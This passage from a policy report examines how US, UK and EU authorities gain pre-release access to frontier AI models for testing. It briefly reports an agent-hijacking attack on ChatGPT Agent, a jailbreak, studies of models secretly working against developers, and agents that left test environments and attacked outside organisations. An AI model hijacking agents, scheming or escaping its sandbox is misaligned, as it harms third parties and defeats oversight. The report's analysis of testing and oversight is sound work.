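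Microsoft has given the most detail about its agreement. Microsoft and NIST will develop shared datasets and procedures for attacking AI systems to find unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse. In a parallel agreement with AISI, Microsoft will study dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft explains that it regularly tests its own models but needs governments' help to test for national security risks, because only they have the necessary expertise.

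Developers have had to deal with several parts of the government at once, although Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing. When CAISI announced the new agreements, Anthropic was fighting two lawsuits over whether the Defense Department could declare it a supply-chain risk, and the president wanted agencies to stop using its tools within six months. Insurance Journal (2026) suggested that this dispute could complicate any testing agreement with the company. The centre's leadership was also unstable. According to the Associated Press, the director it hired in April 2026 was out within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

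### The British memoranda

The British government has published three memoranda with developers. All three are short, voluntary and not legally binding, and they mostly concern matters other than testing.

Anthropic signed first, in February 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one clause on AISI, which says the two sides will continue their research on AI capabilities and security risks. The rest covers public services, science and the economy. The memorandum does not require Anthropic to give AISI access to any model, so Anthropic did not break its published terms when it withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

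DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July of that year, is worded more loosely still. The two sides agree to work together on understanding capabilities and risks, which "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI and setting up a programme for sharing technical information. The memorandum does not mention access before release.

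Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google DeepMind will provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models" until December 2028. The phrase is encouraging but vague. It could mean access to the weights, but it could also mean just a faster connection, or access on launch day ahead of other researchers.

The same document covers a version of Google's Gemini model for government departments and another based on England's school curriculum. Google and DSIT therefore added that signing would not affect the company's chances of winning public contracts. That protects the tendering process, but the same minister wants Google's models for schools and is responsible for the institute that tests them.

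These memoranda must be only part of the arrangement. Two of them refer to an existing partnership between the developer and AISI, and AISI could hardly run tests without agreeing on security and confidentiality. The working terms are presumably in separate, unpublished documents.

### The terms of an agreement

The table shows what the two governments and the developers had disclosed about the main terms by early December 2026.

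| Term | Public | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "Major new models" in the US memoranda of 2024 | Who decides whether a model is major |
| Time before release | Dates of some individual tests | Any guaranteed minimum |
| Safeguards-off versions | Developers often supply them | Whether testers can insist on one |
| Confidentiality | AISI's code names and restricted staff lists | The developers' own conditions |
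| Who sees the results | Evaluators from other US agencies can take part | Limits on passing results to others |
| Publication | AISI publishes some results, and the US centre has stopped | Whether a developer can block or edit a report |
| A bad finding | Testers give the developer feedback | Any duty to repair the model or delay its release |
| Ending the agreement | Google's British memorandum lasts 36 months | Notice periods in the working agreements |

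Developers' past practice gives an idea of some of the terms they have been willing to accept. In a 2025 survey, OpenAI said it had given outside testers of its o3 model both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). Having both lets testers start early and still confirm their findings on the final model.

Developers usually give outside testers little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects dates from published reports, which suggest that AISI's short time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was typical. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, spent eight days on GPT-5.5. The longest of these periods, two weeks, is half of the 20 business days described as appropriate in the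 EU's code of practice.

The agreements are least clear about what happens after a bad finding. NIST wrote in May 2026 that they support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a developer may ignore a finding. A government can still press a company in other ways. In June 2026 two White House offices, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request came from officials who set policy, and no public evidence shows that it resulted from a CAISI test.

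### Two joint tests from 2025

CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent led OpenAI to fix two software flaws. CyberScoop reported that CAISI found an attack that combined the flaws with a hijacking technique and could take over another user's agent. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

The company could move that fast because the product runs on the company's own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. CAISI contributed people who understood both ordinary software flaws and attacks on AI models, and the work required both kinds of knowledge. The agreements allow testing before and after release, and in this case the test after release was more important because the flaws were in a product the public was already using.

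AISI's work with OpenAI that year started earlier in development. From May to August 2025, it tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models without guardrails, its internal monitoring models and policy guidance, and some custom tools. Testing began before ChatGPT Agent came out in July and GPT-5 in August, so AISI could report weaknesses while OpenAI was still building the safeguards.

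AISI had roughly three months for this, compared with one week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers seem to find it easier to give testers time for work on improving safeguards than for work that might delay a launch. Both 2025 tests also found flaws that the developer wanted to fix, so they are weak evidence of how a company would respond if testers found something it could fix only by retraining the model or abandoning the release.

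### The dispute over who tests first

Britain's agreements with developers guaranteed it little, as became clear in September 2026. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the US government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, which, however, described the request as a change of policy, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment.

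Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, but pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the policy covered every new model and US agencies finished with Astra early enough to leave the British some time, or the Americans were applying the policy unevenly, but the public record does not show which.

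The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, part of a September 2025 technology deal with the United Kingdom, commits the two countries to advancing the partnership between CAISI and AISI, with staff exchanges and joint work to understand the most advanced models. Despite this commitment, one partner later asked companies to keep such models from the other.

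A developer would probably also have found the September request hard to refuse, given what had happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the US government ordered it to keep its latest models from foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it had no other easy way to comply. RUSI, a London defence think tank, recounts these events in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* and connects them to an executive order from earlier that month, which asks developers to let the US government preview certain models before any other partner.

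The United States reversed course within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI had kept its access to the most powerful models. He had lobbied for the change, and he said a recent meeting hosted by King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives bring it about, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

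Neither government seems to have published the terms of the reversal, so it is unclear whether AISI can now test at the same time as US agencies or still has to wait for them. Waiting matters a great deal when developers allow a week or two for all testing. If US agencies took the first ten days of a two-week period, AISI would have four days left, enough for its automated tests but not for a full examination. The simplest solution would be for the two bodies to test in parallel and share the work, as they did in 2024.

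The king's meeting has since produced another voluntary document, the Dumfries House Principles. By early December 2026, its signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Its ten principles commit developers to a "human-centred approach" to AI. Such a broad pledge could not have prevented the September dispute, because it was not the companies that had changed their minds about British testing.

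### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have also begun to let private evaluators work inside their companies. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI announced its first agreements that November, with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

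Depending on the task, these evaluators can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. No testing body is publicly known to have this much access to a frontier developer. The evaluators may also be able to stay longer, as OpenAI plans further "embedded engagements", whereas government testers typically get remote access to a nearly finished model shortly before its launch.

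The White House is encouraging a similar approach. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord accepting voluntary safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and set a goal of having a committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

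Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, told the Associated Press that this leaves government testers with an unclear mission. He asked what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thought that leaving the role vague weakens independent checks.

For now, private evaluators mostly supplement government testing. None of OpenAI's four announced projects examines whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and private evaluators usually lack the clearances to test that properly. Their work overlaps with the government's in alignment and control. AISI's test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems that were off limits is close to what Apollo and METR will study with much better access. Private evaluators could displace the government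 in these areas, because officials may decide that a $10 million testing centre adds nothing.

But Goodfire, a private evaluator, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish its findings. A government deciding whether to warn hospitals about a new kind of cyberattack needs answers to its own questions before the launch. The developer could help by giving AISI and CAISI the private evaluators' full reports, which would take little extra work once the reports were written. The two bodies could then spend their time on whatever the private evaluators had missed.

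### The arguments for and against voluntary access

Defenders of voluntary agreements argue that they give governments faster and deeper access than a law would. The US experience supports the claim about speed. The US institute signed its first agreements within a year of its founding, while Congress had still not given it a permanent legal basis more than two years later. NIST also says it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology. A law has to define in advance what counts as a model or as access, and a definition written in 2023 might well have left out agents.

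Defenders of voluntary agreements can argue that they allow deeper access, citing AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025, when the company shared safeguard prototypes and custom tools. Few legislators would have thought to demand these, and a company complying only because it had to would be unlikely to volunteer them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's outside testing as open-ended work in which testers apply their own methods. If the law required access, OpenAI's lawyers might review every request and hand over the minimum.

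Critics of government controls also object to the delays they cause. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that other countries would not wait while America slowed itself down. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, which quotes him, argues that the American system has become less voluntary and now resembles a gate on release. If so, the United States has some of the disadvantages of a compulsory system but no public law that sets out anyone's rights.

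One case counts against the common worry that testers will hold back criticism to keep their access. In September 2026 AISI published embarrassing results for GPT-6 Astra, and by December OpenAI had still let it test the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the model's safeguards disabled. But this is only one company, and testers could also hold back in ways that outsiders would never see.

The more serious weakness is that the evidence of deep access comes from the companies most willing to give it. Five developers had agreements with the American government in May 2026, but Meta, which was also building frontier models, was not one of them. Nobody knows how much a reluctant developer would show, and a developer that has found something alarming in its own model has the strongest reason to be reluctant.

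Companies can also change the terms. After government and private tests reached real people's systems in July 2026, OpenAI said it would review how it decides on testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. That was a reasonable response to a real danger, but it also means that the developer alone can end the kind of access testers need most to measure dangerous capabilities.

Governments can combine legal requirements with voluntary agreements. A law could guarantee a minimum, such as 20 business days with a safeguards-off version of each new frontier model, and leave companies free to offer more. Developers might then offer less beyond the minimum than they do now. This is the best remaining argument for relying on voluntary agreements alone, but it is weak because developers now often give only a single week of access.

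Even without a law, both governments could publish a standard agreement with the sensitive parts removed. They could also announce when a developer has released a frontier model without giving them access first. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the press and a letter to a parliamentary committee. Regularly publishing a list of such releases would cost almost nothing, and a company would have to weigh the publicity of refusing access against the inconvenience of a test.

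## Classified testing in the United States under Executive Order 14409

The American government now has another arrangement for examining unreleased models besides CAISI's agreements. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA the leading role in judging how well AI models can attack computers. The rules are public, but the tests are classified, and almost nothing is publicly known about the results.

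### The testing scheme step by step

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the scheme in section 3. The heads of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to set it up. The Defense Department was to act through the NSA and Homeland Security through CISA. The three department heads had to consult several others, including the Commerce Department through NIST.

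The first task was to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and to choose a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director (the White House's coordinator of cyber policy), the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department. NIST gives input on the benchmark's design but is not listed among those consulted on this decision. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored.

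The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. For example, a power company might use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers have a similar model.

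Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave the NSA two days would still be within the terms. A full 30 days would be slightly longer than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. CyberScoop reported in May that an earlier draft gave agencies 90 days, but Trump postponed signing it. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

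The order does not authorise any licence or permit for releasing a model, but developers cannot opt out of the label, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out. He complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The inability to opt out matters mostly for released models, which the NSA can test through an ordinary account. To run its benchmark on an unreleased closed model, the agency needs the developer's cooperation.

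### Gaps in the order

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Testing for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers therefore remains with CAISI and the Energy Department under their older arrangements. The order does not require anyone to publish the threshold, the results or the number of models tested.

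The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further weaknesses. The scheme will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. It relies on existing budgets, and collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems gives hackers a reason to attack those systems.

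The order also does not specify what happens after a bad result. The Brennan Center asks what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the testers finished, or if they and the developer disagreed about how to fix a problem. As the order is written, the developer could release the model anyway.

The government can use powers outside the order to restrict AI models, as it showed ten days after Trump signed the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to impose restrictions that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited an undisclosed security concern. According to a letter from five Democratic senators published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The department lifted the last restrictions after 18 days of private negotiations.

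The new testing process was not yet in place, so it cannot have produced this decision. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its findings had little influence on what happened. A developer thinking of refusing the NSA access now has to consider penalties that the order does not mention. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that if many companies join, taking part could become a standard the others have to meet.

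### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was finished, but it did not release the document or describe how it would measure models' abilities (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official said that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so testing had not necessarily begun. The document was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

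In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The order provides for early access only to covered models, but the NSA has a practical reason to ask for more, since it cannot know which models pass the threshold until it has tested them.

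The government does not appear to have published a list of participating developers. OpenAI and Anthropic probably let the government test their models early, judging by the restricted release of GPT-5.6 and American bodies' access to Mythos 5.1. Outsiders can't tell whether they do so under the framework, under their agreements with CAISSI, or because someone in the White House asked them to.

On 4 October Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate government efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times. None of the four comes from the Commerce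 Department, and the announced tasks do not include testing models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, which he thought overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

### CAISSI's loss of influence

Intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department already disagreed in May over who should test models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order settled the dispute in the NSA's favour for classified cyber tests.

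The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the June instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its assessments was meant as a pause while the administration implemented the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's sources said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to continue testing models internally.

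The halt was not complete. In July CAISI and AISI released a joint preliminary assessment, which found that the safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In October CAISSI also helped write the guidance on AI agents that exceed their limits, together with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). If Chinese models are the main exception, the public will get official warnings about foreign products but not about the American models that most American companies use.

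Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, but argued that public findings help other researchers and have steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

The five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August to ask which agencies evaluate models, whether independent experts could help with the benchmarking, and how a company could contest a decision. The framework was still secret when their 30-day deadline for an answer passed. On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI could not publish its assessments. He was also concerned that CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese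 models, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own AI Action Plan.

Khanna also asked about CAISI's directors. The first, Collin Burns, was a respected AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic. The White House removed him in April after four days, partly because of its hostility to that company, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. Khanna cited reports that the White House had pushed Fall out too, but a Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Sixteen weeks later, CAISI still had no permanent director.

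CAISSI's informal reporting to a White House office makes it harder for Congress to find out who chose which models to test or who held back a finding. The Associated Press, which described the arrangement in November, did not report that anyone had changed a result, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about CAISSI. Closer ties to the White House could give the tests more influence, since CAISI's tests had little effect in June when officials decided whether to restrict Anthropic's models. But officials who hear a finding early can also suppress it, and CAISSI has no permanent director who could object.

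### The case for secrecy

The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it knows a great deal about what a skilled attacker needs. Because it has cleared staff and classified computers, its tests can include software flaws that the public doesn't know about. Keeping these tests secret avoids revealing the flaws to attackers and keeps the tests useful for longer.

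In the autumn of 2026, American developers told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now used to protect things like bank payments and private messages. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and Cairncross's office confirmed this without saying which systems were affected. They had assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The NSA also told agencies with national security systems to upgrade their encryption, and to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

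The agencies could thus give useful advice without publishing instructions for an attack. But the developers made the discoveries themselves, and nothing public connects them to the classified benchmark. Independent cryptographers can't properly check the reassurance without knowing which systems are affected.

### The lack of outside correction

A classified benchmark could contain as many errors as FrontierMath did, and far fewer people could notice them. If a faulty scorer marked successful attacks as failures, a dangerous model could score below the threshold, and nobody outside the government would have reason to suspect it.

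Even a benchmark without errors gives uncertain results near the threshold. Suppose that it had 50 tasks and the NSA covered every model that solved at least half of them in a single run. A model with a 45 percent chance of solving each task would still pass about 28 percent of the time:

P(at least 25 successes in 50 tasks, at 45 percent each) ≈ 0.28

The token limit could matter even more, as AISI found when it raised its own. The NSA could therefore change which models are covered just by changing the limit, and the public would not know.

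The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly to the NSA's director both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. Nobody with the right expertise outside the process can catch a mistake. Developers and academics can at least dispute the method behind AISI's published tests.

The NSA may also have mixed motives. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA therefore wants to use the models it tests, much as the national laboratories do. Because it hacks foreign networks, it might also prefer not to disclose an attack that a model has discovered, so that it could use the attack itself. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

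Secrecy affects developers and their customers too. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can for a federal standard. Foreign companies may hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency. The five senators worried that customers who cannot predict when they might lose access to American models will turn to Chinese ones.

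Much of this secrecy seems unnecessary. The NSA has good reasons to hide its tasks and any attacks that work, but it could still publish how many models it tested, what access it had, how many tokens it allowed and how uncertain its scores were. Naming the covered models would probably add little to the risk that criminals learn which ones are worth misusing, because AISI already publishes cyber results for named models.

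### Checks by federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using outside assessors who can work with secret material. They would come from federally funded research and development centres, which are independent organisations that do long-term research for the government. The Federation suggests centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT (Lincoln Laboratory) and Carnegie Mellon University (the Software Engineering Institute). The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and federal agencies would still make the final decision about each model. The government already uses a similar arrangement to approve cloud services for its agencies.

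These centres have experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so, unlike private auditors, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They are less independent of the NSA because they already work with the agencies that run the benchmark. A centre that hopes for more defence contracts might be reluctant to report that the NSA's test is badly designed. The assessors should therefore also send their reports to the congressional intelligence committees, which can read classified material.

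The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. NIST expects to pay $200,000 a year for an average new post, so ten assessors would cost $2 million a year, and cleared specialists could well cost more. The $2 million would be a small sum for the Defense Department but a fifth of CAISSI's budget.

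Time is the bigger problem, because if the assessors needed ten of the 30 days, the NSA would have only 20 left for its own tests. The assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the tasks, the scoring and the threshold before a model arrives, and then repeating only a sample of the tests on each model. Each extra person with access to an unreleased model makes a leak somewhat more likely, which is another reason to do most of the checking in advance.

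The federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order contains none, although early access to a powerful model could give a company an advantage over competitors. Published criteria would let a hospital or power company see whether it qualified, without revealing anything about the benchmark.

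## Legal powers to compel access to models

By early December 2026, the European Union had the strongest legal power to make a developer open a frontier model to government testers. In the United States, such powers existed only in bills before Congress. The United Kingdom relied entirely on developers' consent. China required companies to submit to checks before offering a chatbot to the public, but mostly to control the chatbot's political content.

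### From request to fine in the EU

The EU's powers cover general-purpose models, including the frontier models on the European market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request documents from providers (*Article 91*), conduct its own evaluations of models (*Article 92*), request that providers take certain measures (*Article 93*) and impose fines (*Article 101*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the procedure for using these powers.

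If the AI Office doubts that a developer tested a model properly for cyber risks, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires the developer to draw up, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, but it doesn't have to. The formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because the office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about the models.

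If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. For models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, it can also carry out an evaluation without first asking for information, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

The Commission then issues a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. It can appoint outside experts to do the work. When judging an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR and Apollo Research, which both made agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. The rule doesn't exclude them automatically, but a developer under examination can object to an expert.

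After an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided it finds at first sight that the developer has broken the Act.

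The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act, ignores a request for information, refuses to take a measure the Commission requests, or denies access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can also see the evidence, with other companies' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time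 in court.

A fine does not give the regulator access to the model, and a rich developer might prefer to pay it. Article 101 of the EU AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no daily rate. Losing the European market is therefore probably a stronger threat than the fine.

### Weights, safeguards and unreleased models

Article 92 allows access through APIs (software interfaces) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The July regulation specifies that the Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

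The regulation deals with two practical problems that testers have under voluntary agreements. AISI has to ask companies not to log its tests, whereas the Commission can require them to switch logging off. The Commission can also specify a minimum connection speed.

A developer could challenge a demand for weights in court, because Article 92 does not mention weights and a regulation that implements a law cannot add powers that the law doesn't contain. The Commission could reply that the phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad and that source code is only an example. The Commission probably has the better argument, but no court has yet decided the question. Testers could also access the weights on the developer's machines without receiving a copy.

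Neither text mentions safeguards-off versions. But developers must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation, and a filter that blocks dangerous requests materially impedes a test of dangerous capabilities. The Commission can therefore very likely require developers to switch off such filters. If the developer's staff use a helpful-only version, the Commission can ask for that too. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a developer train such a version from scratch. If the Commission's testers had access to the weights and the right to alter a copy, they could remove the refusals themselves.

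Legal powers to compel access are hardest to apply to unreleased models. Article 92 of the EU AI Act does not say that the Commission can evaluate models before release, although Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that it can. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before that point.

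Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025 support this reading. Under them, the life cycle starts at the main training run, and later versions from the same developer count as the same model. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

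The Commission's power to evaluate a model before launch probably depends on how the developer made it. The Commission has a good case if the model is a further-trained version of one already on sale in Europe, but a much weaker one if the developer trained it from scratch and has not yet released it. A developer may also be able to avoid evaluation of a finished model by not offering it in Europe. Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of American organisations, so the AI Office could probably demand access only if it counted as a new version of a model already on the European market.

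The same gap affects models that cause harm during testing, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to collect data. An agent that leaves its test environment by accident and attacks outside companies fits that definition badly, so the exemption may still apply.

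### Use of the EU powers so far

The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right because his firm represents developers and saw the process directly.

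The Commission sent two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and also asked about copyright. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Arab 48 reported that some were Chinese.

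Lawyers describe the requests' legal force differently. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems, the Act distinguishes between simple requests, which a company may leave unanswered, and formal decisions. Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models. The developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. The requests were therefore probably binding despite their title. This has not mattered in practice so far because, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, all the companies answered the security questions.

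On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had attacked outside organisations. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

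Virkkunen said that companies must report such incidents and had done so, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A basic weakness of requests for information is that a developer can answer every question honestly and still leave out an incident it hasn't noticed. An evaluation could at least show how the model behaves.

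The Commission does not appear to have ordered any evaluation under Article 92, requested any measure under Article 93 or fined a model developer by early December. Virkkunen told reporters that investigations could follow. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers report, such as how much compute they used and how their models scored.

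The Commission has reasons to start with questions, which take few resources and may show which model it should examine. Developers also have more time to bring some older models into compliance because they released them before the duties began in August 2025. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the 74 days between the first and second sets of requests. If the Commission works through each step in order, it may finish evaluating a model only after the developer has replaced it.

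### Bills in the United States Congress

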